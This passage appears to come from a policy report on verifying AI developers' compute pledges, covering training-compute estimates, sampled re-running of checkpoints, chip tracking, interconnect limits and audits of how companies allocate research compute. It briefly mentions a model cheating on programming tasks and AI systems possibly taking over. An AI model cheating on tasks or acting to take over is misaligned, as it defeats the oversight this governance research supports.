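Electricity use provides a third estimate. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so the run in the example would draw about 100 megawatts and use roughly 350 gigawatt-hours in 145 days. The electricity supplier keeps its own record of consumption.

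Utilisation is the main source of uncertainty, because invoices don't record it. If an auditor knows only that 100,000 H100s ran for 145 days, the total could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, at 20% utilisation, to 7.5 × 10^26, at 60%. Numerical precision adds to the uncertainty because it affects the chips' peak speed. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. By that standard, comparing the two totals can't confirm that a developer has kept a pledge to halve training compute.

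Better records greatly reduce the error. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 6ND rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below a detailed count that includes the extra work of processing long texts. An auditor who can see the model's architecture, the token counts and the measured utilisation could therefore check a claim that training compute was halved. Reading every chip's log would be impractical, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour, or roughly 7,000 times during the example run. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster.

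They also recommend that developers notify the regulator shortly before training starts, once they have settled the configuration and committed the chips. The notice would give the planned number of chips, expected utilisation and likely duration. An auditor could later compare the notice with the training records, so a developer that meant to under-report would have to prepare a consistent false account before the run began.

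Cloud companies can confirm part of what a developer declares. They record which chips a customer rents, for how long and with what network, and Ansari rates the use of these records as deployable now. The records give an upper limit on a run's compute, because the customer may have used some of the chips for something else. They are weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same firm, and one company's records miss part of a run that the developer splits between providers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so an EU regulator would also need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest an alternative, in which developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies to vouch for them.

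### Re-running parts of the training

A developer's records could be consistent with one another but false, so an auditor can test them by repeating some of the training. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and the other values needed to resume the run. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the declared steps on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

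This approach grew out of an earlier method, proof-of-learning. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit built a wider monitoring scheme around similar ideas. As Erben and colleagues describe it, chips would log their own activity, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and governments would track chips through the supply chain.

Another method from 2023, proof-of-training-data, looks for statistical traces of training so that the auditor has less to re-run. A language model briefly overfits to text it has just seen, so a checkpoint predicts recent training text unusually well, and the auditor can infer roughly the order in which the model saw the data. But *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that the method doesn't rule out training on undeclared data. This is a serious gap for a compute pledge, because training on that data would take additional compute.

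A newer method, *SciCheck* (2026), combines statistical tests with re-running, on the grounds that statistics alone can't show that anyone actually carried out the declared computation. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each segment it saves the starting checkpoint, a list of the data used and the final weights.
2. It publishes a hash of these records, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered them later.
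3. A random draw then selects the segments for checking. The draw uses a number that doesn't exist until after the developer has published the hash, so the developer can't prepare only the segments that the auditor will see.
4. The auditor re-runs those segments and measures how far the results are from the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips can round the same calculation differently. The auditor therefore needs to set a tolerance in advance. It should be loose enough for accurately declared runs to pass, but not so loose that falsely declared ones could pass too.

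If a share p of the segments is false and an auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for repeated attempts. Suppose the developer divides the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 segments and a tenth of them are false. Checking 30 segments would have about a 96% chance of exposing the fraud. It would take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 0.3% of the original compute, or about 43 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If only one segment in a hundred were false, the auditor would have to check about 300 for a similar chance.

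Random checks are therefore poor at finding a falsehood confined to a few segments. An auditor could improve the chance of finding one by also checking the segments where the weights changed most, since a large amount of undeclared training would probably cause an unusually large change.

Storing the checkpoints also takes a lot of space. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each one takes up roughly a terabyte, so 10,000 would need about 10,000 terabytes. In *SciCheck*, a draw after each pass through the training data selects some segments, and the developer can delete the rest. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once, so their developers would need to hold draws more often than once per pass. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes saving fewer checkpoints and recomputing the missing ones during the audit, which saves storage but adds computation to the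 audit. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme in which a committee's own machines repeat the declared updates, involves the same tradeoff in setting the interval between checkpoints.

Liu and Sharma reduce the resources needed for the checks by taking a fingerprint of the weights, measured along a fixed set of directions, at every update. If a developer secretly changes the weights between two updates, the change either shows up in the fingerprint or has to affect many weights, which makes it easier to find with an occasional re-run. In their tests, the system slowed training by up to 19% and used up to 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown would extend the 145-day run to about 172 days. But they tested the system only on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and designed it mainly to help researchers trust one another's results. Their practical version also assumes that the trainer can't tamper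 with the program that signs the records, which is a big assumption to make about a large company with a strong reason to cheat.

Re-running the declared training steps shows that they lead from the starting weights to the finished model, but not where the starting weights came from. If a developer began with a model it had already trained, the declared run would pass this check and the earlier compute would stay hidden. The auditor therefore has to check that the run started from random weights, or trace the starting model back through its training. If a pledge also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, the auditor has to re-run samples of that generation.

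### Checking a model's size

An auditor can check the number of parameters more easily than the number of training operations, because the weights still exist after training. The weight file gives the dimensions of every table of numbers in the network, from which the auditor can calculate the total number of parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the code shows how many experts process each token, so the auditor can also calculate the number of active parameters.

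The auditor then has to confirm that the file belongs to the model customers use. The auditor can run it on a set of prompts and compare its answers with those of the live service. Another method is to compare a hash of the file with a hash of the weights on the serving machines. Scher and Thiergart discuss a stronger version that uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only approved code. These could let the auditor confirm that the examined model is the one in use without seeing its weights. However, existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced government.

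Memory use gives a rougher check. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a 400-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight needs at least ten chips. If an auditor finds that each copy runs on four chips, the model could have 400 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, but not at 8 or 16. An auditor who knows the precision of the weights can therefore calculate a maximum model size from memory use, but not a minimum, because chips also hold working data for the conversations they are processing, and some memory may be empty.

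An outsider without access to the developer's machines can only estimate a model's size from its behaviour. Li's test of factual recall is too imprecise to confirm that a developer has halved a model's size.

Correct parameter counts for every model a company sells don't show that it has no larger model. Verifying a pledge to cap the size of all models, including unreleased ones and those used only to train other models, therefore also requires finding undeclared training runs.

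### Counting chips and finding sites

The search for undeclared runs starts with the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month. These chips are probably scattered among many owners, so a million is an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

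New chips are easier to track than old ones. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An inspectorate could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it to a registered data centre.

Inspectors could then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments granted access. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer could spread one training run over many buildings. Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places, since a fast enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. Each chip would need a secret key to sign its replies, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

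Counting chips shows how much computing a developer could have done, but not how it used the chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Inspectors therefore also need the developer's account of how it used its chips. If they know the total chip-hours available and can confirm the declared uses, they can calculate whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden training run.

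At a large company, even a small share of unexplained compute could hide a large training run. A developer with a million H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If an auditor can't explain 1% of that, about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP is unaccounted for, which is more than the EU and US thresholds. To rule out a hidden run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the auditor would have to account for more than 99.6% of the company's compute.

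Some data centres may not appear in any register, but satellites can find large ones by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has an array of cooling towers or large chillers, which is unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier of satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

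Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but that load could come from a cryptocurrency mine, paper mill or smelter rather than AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often analysts monitoring power use would mistake other computing for AI training.

A site just too small for satellites to detect reliably could carry out a significant training run. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months, and 1,000 would reach 10^25 in the same time. If a government deliberately hid the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Satellite and power data can therefore help detect large secret projects, but they aren't enough on their own to enforce a low threshold.

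### Limits on the network between chips

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas chips that serve customers mostly send and receive text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, examine how a developer could use this difference to show that it isn't doing large training runs. The developer would cap the speed of the connections inside its data centre at a level fast enough for customers' questions and answers but too slow for training.

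For the 70-billion-parameter model, one set of updates at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending it would take about 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second and about 130 days at 100 kilobits per second. A training run can involve hundreds of thousands of such exchanges. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, governments could securely limit connections to 100 kilobits per second with a year's preparation.

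Scher and Thiergart suggest a milder arrangement in which chips sit in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need access to the building and its cables but not to any code, so the developer's secrets would be fairly safe. Each group could still train a small model. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

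A larger concern is that researchers are learning to train models with much less communication, by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. As these methods improve, a given speed limit slows training less. Lowering the limit would compensate, but would eventually interfere with legitimate services that move a lot of data, such as video.

### Sixteen chips at an unmonitored site

Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any site with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5, or 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so they would need 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

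So a single site below the chip limit can't break the main ban within a reasonable time. But the same 16 chips would reach the agreement's 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in about 145 days and its 10^22 FLOP threshold for monitoring training in about two weeks. Inspectors would need other evidence to enforce those rules at small sites.

Several sites could also work together. If they lost no time to communication, ten sites would need about five months to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a hundred would need about two weeks. To prevent this, the agreement limits connections between unmonitored chips to 25 gigabits per second. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the limit is meant to be one that ordinary people would never break by accident but that would stop anyone from joining small clusters together to train a dangerous model. It is slower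 than the connections inside AI data centres and faster than almost any home internet connection. If training over slow connections becomes practical, the limit will no longer prevent small clusters from being joined this way, and inspectors will have to rely more on tracing the chips.

Better training methods also shorten the four years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run that starts two years from now will need a ninth of the compute to match today's 10^24 FLOP model, and 16 H100s could finish it in a little over five months. The chip limit would therefore have to fall along with the compute threshold.

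### People who know about the run

A large training run involves engineers, data-centre staff and suppliers, any of whom might report it. The United Nations brief lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification, alongside audits, software and hardware. In the EU, a directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

If 200 people knew about a forbidden run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. With 20 people it would be about 18%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because an organisation planning to cheat would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. Whistleblowing is therefore a better safeguard against a public company with thousands of employees than against a secret government project. Unlike most technical checks, it can reveal an undeclared run even if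 the insider doesn't know how much compute the run used.

### Six layers of verification

No single method covers both declared and undeclared runs well. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement without the others:

- security features inside AI chips, which log what the chips do;
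- devices on the network cables, which copy the data passing between chips so that an auditor can compare it with the declared work;
- sensors such as power meters, which estimate how much computing took place, combined with partial re-running of the declared work;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

The scheme is for rules about large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of AI chips for several months. They assume that some governments will try hard to cheat. For each layer, they ask whether the developer produced its declared models as it claims, whether those models have the required properties, whether the developer has accounted for all use of known data centres, and whether anyone has hidden chips.

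Several imperfect layers of verification can be much stronger than one. If each of the six layers had an even chance of missing a violation and the layers were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But some could fail for the same reason. A government that had secured the loyalty of everyone involved might defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and much of the intelligence work. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of missing the violation would rise to about 6%.

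Only the layers that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. One unsolved problem is recognising code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. Their paper is early work, based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and had not gone through formal peer review.

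The table gives the readiness of the main methods in 2026 and the largest error each leaves.

| Method | Readiness | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing design and hardware calculations | Highly feasible under existing EU powers (Erben and colleagues) | Up to a factor of two without detailed records |
| Cloud companies' records | Deployable now (Ansari) | Misses chips the developer owns and runs split between providers |
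| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term (Ansari) | Customers can divide their use between providers |
| Re-running sampled segments | Tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters (Liu and Sharma) | Compute used outside the declared run |
| Chip counts and site inspections | Could start at once, given access (Scher and Thiergart) | Chips that nobody has traced |
| Satellite and power data | Power monitoring deployable now for coarse detection (Ansari) | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
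| Network speed limits | About a year of preparation (*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*) | Training that needs little communication |
| Meters inside chips | Need research and development (Ansari) | Tampering, and older chips without meters |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Need little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | Loyal or frightened staff |

Meters inside chips would measure training compute most directly. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, but engineers designed these to find faults, and software can access them, so a determined owner could probably interfere with the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. Many of today's chips will still be in use then.

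The methods that need research matter most for treaties between rival governments. A pledge by one company is easier to check, because the company deals with auditors, investors, suppliers and courts, and usually can't call on a state to hide its data centres. An auditor with the company's design records, cloud bills and a list of its chips could already confirm a large cut in a declared training run. Ruling out an undeclared run would still require accounting for the rest of the company's compute.

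### Secrecy and false alarms

Developers have good reason to worry about what auditors learn. To calculate training compute from a model's design, an auditor needs the architecture and the amount of training data, which many companies treat as trade secrets. The hardware calculation uses the number of chips and the length of the run, which are less sensitive, and this is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation. To re-run a segment of training, an auditor needs the weights, code and data, which are the company's most valuable assets.

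*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes a way to limit what the auditor sees. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between chips and give the auditor only hashes of it, while the developer keeps the records. Later the auditor picks some of the records at random, and the developer feeds them into isolated computers that check the work and release only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because separate machines repeat the calculations and compare results. Cankaya thinks such a system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He presents the design as a draft and invites criticism, and nobody has shown that it works in a full-sized data centre.

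Cankaya also argues that checking total training FLOP isn't enough to prevent covert AI development, because the total shows little about what the chips were doing. The proposed system would therefore collect evidence on each piece of work the chips do. This evidence would give much stronger assurance than a declared total, but collecting it would require equipment throughout the data centre and far more access than companies now allow.

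In theory, a developer could keep its secrets by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing its contents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove this way than inference, because it lasts longer, involves far more computation and often includes random choices. Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes a little under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading model. Researchers are still working on the idea, which was among the subjects of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), where more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get reliable evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access.

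Even an honest developer will sometimes fail a check. A hash may not match because a chip flipped a bit, or a re-run may fall outside the tolerance because of a software update. The agreement won't last long if the auditor treats every mismatch as cheating, but the checks won't deter cheating if the developer can dismiss every mismatch as a fault. Cankaya proposes measuring the rate of each kind of fault before the system goes into use, and having both sides agree in advance on what the developer must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

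## Verifying how a company divides its compute

An auditor who accounts for nearly all of a company's chips to rule out an undeclared training run also learns what share of the company's compute goes to improving its models. Several proposals from 2026 would limit that share, regardless of the size of any single run.

Lifland favours a limit on all the compute used for AI R&D, because limits on training runs let a company keep experimenting and build up a software overhang. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute and a progressive tax below it, with a cap on single runs only as a backstop against evasion. The hard cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse, and the tax is for harms that grow steadily as AI improves.

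To check such limits, Lifland proposes verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), in which companies regularly report how they divide their compute and an outside auditor verifies the reports. He argues that even rules that don't mention compute need something like this. To enforce a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, an auditor has to confirm that no internal research job is using the new model. The auditor also has to check that the company isn't doing the same research through an outside customer's account or with a rival's model.

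### From job logs to an audited report

Larsen and Dean set out in November 2026 how a company could produce these reports. The company first logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also records the code and data, and links to any jobs and AI agents that the job started. An auditor needs those links to trace an agent's work back to the project it served. For customers' requests, the log records the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on it. The log also includes the conversation unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it, so an auditor has less evidence about customers with such agreements.

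The company then converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because companies use many kinds of chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as one shared pool and doesn't publish how much of each it has. Suppose a company serves customers on 100,000 H100s and does research on 50,000 newer chips, each three times as fast. Research then takes 60% of its compute. If the company counts each new chip as only two H100s, research appears to take 50%. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

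Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, the generation of training data, the training of stronger models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, because chips are broken, held in reserve or newly installed. Larsen and Dean illustrate the result for a company before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities:

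| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer requests that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer requests | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. The figures are invented, but the capabilities share in the first column is close to the 66% or more of compute spending that Anthropic devotes to training, research and internal use. The two can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's figure includes safety work and is a share of dollars spent, not chip-hours.

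The company would publish its figures perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute reported as outside that category really went to capabilities, the sample would very probably include at least one such project, but someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

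Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these reports where false statements carry a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. Executives could still lie, and employees could mislead their own leaders. Staff could also gradually classify more borderline work as safety research without anyone deciding to cheat. But a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a strong reason to have them checked internally.

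Finally, an auditor verifies the report. The United Nations brief lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon, but Larsen and Dean think their basic method would fail if a company were under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that additional checks could keep the error to about 6% even then. That figure describes a proposed design and has not come from a real audit.

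If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 20% for capabilities could be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reports. An auditor could still tell 26% from the original 66%, and so could verify a large shift of compute. But 6% of a large company's compute is enough for a very large secret training run, so an audit this accurate couldn't enforce a ban on large runs.

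It is also unclear who would do the auditing. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article, reports that companies and evaluators have not settled who pays for outside evaluations, how much access evaluators get, or whom they report to. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, which OpenAI disputes. If he is right, that fear is a serious problem for VCAD, because an auditor has to ask staff what ambiguous jobs were for.

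### Share and amount

A company can keep its capabilities share at 20% and still do more capabilities research every year. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and cuts the capabilities share from 66% to 20%. Capabilities research drops at once from 66 units to 20. If the company's total compute grows 2.5 times a year, 20% of the total is 50 units after one year. It returns to 66 units after

ln(66/20) / ln(2.5) ≈ 1.3 years,

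or about 16 months.

By then, the company would have had about 218 units for capabilities research without the cut. Its research compute is no longer below the starting level, but it is still 70% below what the company had planned. If total compute grows at the same rate either way, the cut delays each level of research compute by 16 months.

The rate of 2.5 comes from a 2025 study of leading AI supercomputers, cited by Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. A company's total can grow faster than its largest supercomputer, because it can use more of them. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in OpenAI's compute spending is about threefold a year, and Anthropic's compute bill rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Faster growth makes up for the cut sooner:

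| Growth in total compute per year | Cut from 66% to 20% | Cut from 66% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 16 months | 19 months |
| 3× | 13 months | 16 months |
| 3.8× | 11 months | 13 months |

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025. Even if it had cut this work to 20% of its total compute bill by the first half of 2026, it would have spent $1.79 billion on it, about 50% more than a year earlier.

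A cap on the amount of research compute would prevent this. To stay at 20 units, the company in the example would have to lower its capabilities share to 8% after one year and about 3% after two. The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits among the options for slowing AI development, though its main proposals use percentages. A percentage limit is easier for a company to accept because its research can grow with its business. A percentage limit also gives the company a reason to buy more hardware, because at 20%, each additional chip for capabilities research requires four more for other uses.

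### The estimate of a year's delay

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, and progress becomes much faster. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, so they want governments to use the time to establish a more durable policy, such as an international agreement. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

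The estimate probably comes from the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project used for a similar proposal in August. For that proposal, the group ran the model with the median assumptions of two of its forecasters, and with limits on compute starting once AI could fully automate software engineering. Any such model requires an assumption about how far researchers and AI agents can make up for missing experiments, and existing data don't settle the question.

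A one-year delay is at least plausible. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, cutting research from 66% to 15% of a company's compute puts its research compute 19 months behind schedule. The delay in capability should be shorter if the company's researchers and their ideas can partly make up for the lost compute. But this simple comparison leaves out the help that AI models give to research. If the models arrive late, that help also comes late, which lengthens the delay.

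When the extra time comes also matters. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that most of the time gained by a fixed-percentage cap comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. A year's delay could therefore be less useful than it sounds.

### Work on the boundary

Any limit on capabilities work depends on what counts as capabilities work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Cutting the work it covers should slow AI progress considerably, the cut should still do so if companies relabel their projects to avoid it, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Counting everything a company does as capabilities work would meet all three,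 but Westover and Sheffield make exceptions so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and the public keeps access to AI models. They think it is better to count harmless work as capabilities work than to miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they don't worry about activities that use very little compute.

**Safety work that raises capability.** Suppose a team finds a way to detect when a model cheats on programming tasks. The company can use it to make the model more honest, and also to train the model on tasks where cheating used to make the reward unreliable, which makes it a better programmer. Larsen and Dean would count the detection work as capabilities work, because they include anything with a positive effect on capability.

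That rule is hard to evade, but it makes some safety teams compete with capabilities teams for the same 15% or 20%. The company might then cut the safety work most closely tied to its best models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns against accounting rules that discourage responsible efforts to reduce risk, and this rule could be one of them. Westover and Sheffield exempt narrow safety research but would drop the exemption if auditors found it too hard to apply.

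**Customer data used for training.** A company can save its model's conversations with customers and train the next model on them. Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, the compute used to produce those answers then counts as capabilities work, even if the company paraphrases the text first. If the company in their example trained on the answers produced by a further tenth of its customer compute, its capabilities share would rise from 20% to about 25%. Under the AI Futures Project's stricter August proposal, companies would not train on customer data at all.

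A company could report a conversation as customer service in March and decide in November to train on it. It would then have to correct the March report or count the conversation's compute in November. Otherwise it could build up a large store of training data without ever counting the compute used to produce it in its capabilities share.

**Work bought from outside firms.** A company could sell access to its model to a data firm, which has the model attempt thousands of programming tasks, grades the attempts and sells the best ones back. The company's log would show a paying customer, although the work is the same as its own reinforcement learning. Under the August proposal, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data. Larsen and Dean consider the use of outside compute one of the most worrying loopholes, partly because it can happen without deliberate deception. They recommend that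 companies state in each report that they aren't doing this. An auditor could compare that statement with the company's payments to suppliers, which don't appear in chip logs.

**Data generated before the cap.** Suppose a company learns of a 20% cap two months before it starts, and until then uses its whole 66% capabilities share to generate training data for later. In those two months, it would use as much compute as the cap would allow in about six and a half. Some of the data would lose value as models improved, but a collection of difficult problems with checked answers could stay useful for a long time. To close this loophole, the company could start its logs well before the cap and count the compute used to generate stored data when it trains on that data.

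### Floors for customers and published safety research

The August proposal would require a company to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research, instead of capping capabilities work. With the AI Futures Project's allowance for capability gains from the safety research, capabilities work would get the equivalent of 10% of compute, which is still stricter than November's cap of 15%.

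The main advantage of these floors is that nobody has to separate safety research from capabilities research. A company can spend the 25% on either, as long as it publishes the results. If it does capabilities research, it pays the full cost while its competitors share the benefit. But publication can make safety research less useful, because a company won't want to run published experiments on its secret production code.

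The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of 5% and publishing all results and code, except items approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Auditors would see the complete records. If the arrangement produced safety research without much capabilities progress, the government could raise the minimum to 25%. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

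The 70% floor for customers would require Anthropic, which spent at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers in early 2026, to devote about 2.6 times as much to them. It could probably sell much of the added compute, because it says customers want more than it can supply. Free access may have taken up to another 7%, so the rule would have to specify whether free users count as customers.

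It would also have to specify the total that the percentages are measured against. The two floors add up to 95%, but the company in Larsen and Dean's example has 7% of its compute idle and uses some of the rest for misuse classifiers. The company could meet both floors only if the auditor left out idle chips and counted the classifiers as part of serving customers.

### Objections to limits on research compute

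Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, object to limiting research before there is clear evidence of severe risk. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues propose first defining thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. The government would give a company incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research only after the company passed a threshold. They aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm, because governments could regulate badly or misuse their new powers. Some members of the AI Futures Project think it would clearly be good to slow development aggressively now, while others expect little or no benefit yet.

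Other commentators accept the aim but doubt that companies would agree to such deep cuts. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks for a quarter of compute to go to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that goes to safety, which is a weak basis for AI policy. ptd concedes that 25% is far too little, but thinks it would set a useful precedent and that companies could accept it.

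In Larsen and Dean's example, safety research and misuse classifiers together use 8% of the company's compute. If the company raised that to 25% by taking compute from capabilities work, the capabilities share would fall from 66% to 49%. If total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, capabilities work would have as much compute as before in about four months.

Competition with China is a common objection to any limit that applies only to American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. It concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so a large cut in compute sets a company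 back less than one might expect. If so, the cut also delays dangerous capabilities less than its size suggests.

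## Measuring capability directly

Since a compute limit has such an uncertain effect on capability, a company could pledge to limit capability instead. For example, it might promise not to use any model that scores above a certain level on a test until it has better safeguards. The company would not have to lower this limit as algorithms improve, because a good test measures the combined effect of everything that went into the model, including algorithms, distillation and reasoning. The main difficulty is choosing the test and the conditions for running it.

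### A combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, using the method Ho and colleagues used to link 38 benchmarks. ptd's proposal to commit compute to safety once models reach 205 points relies on this index. An index can outlast any single benchmark because its maintainers can add harder tests as models master the old ones. But each addition can shift existing scores slightly, so anyone making a pledge based on the index would have to specify the edition.

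A single overall score can also hide a rise in one dangerous ability. If a model gains 18 points in cybersecurity and loses two in each of nine other subjects, its simple average across the ten stays the same. The ECI's calculation is more complicated but has the same weakness.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which models the index covers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's November report on Anthropic found that progress on the benchmark index Anthropic uses had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, identifies the index as the ECI and adds that the results for public models alone are consistent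 with a single jump and no lasting acceleration. METR warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Evaluators can instead test for the specific abilities a pledge aims to prevent. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cybersecurity and software tasks. The model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks for non-experts but only 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. A company could promise to hold back any model that passes a given share of expert-level tasks. Such a promise is more clearly connected to harm than one based on an index score, but it covers only the dangers evaluators have thought to test for.

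Small tests are also imprecise. If a model passes half of 100 independent tasks, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Evaluators need nearly 400 tasks to narrow the range to five points either way.

### Perplexity

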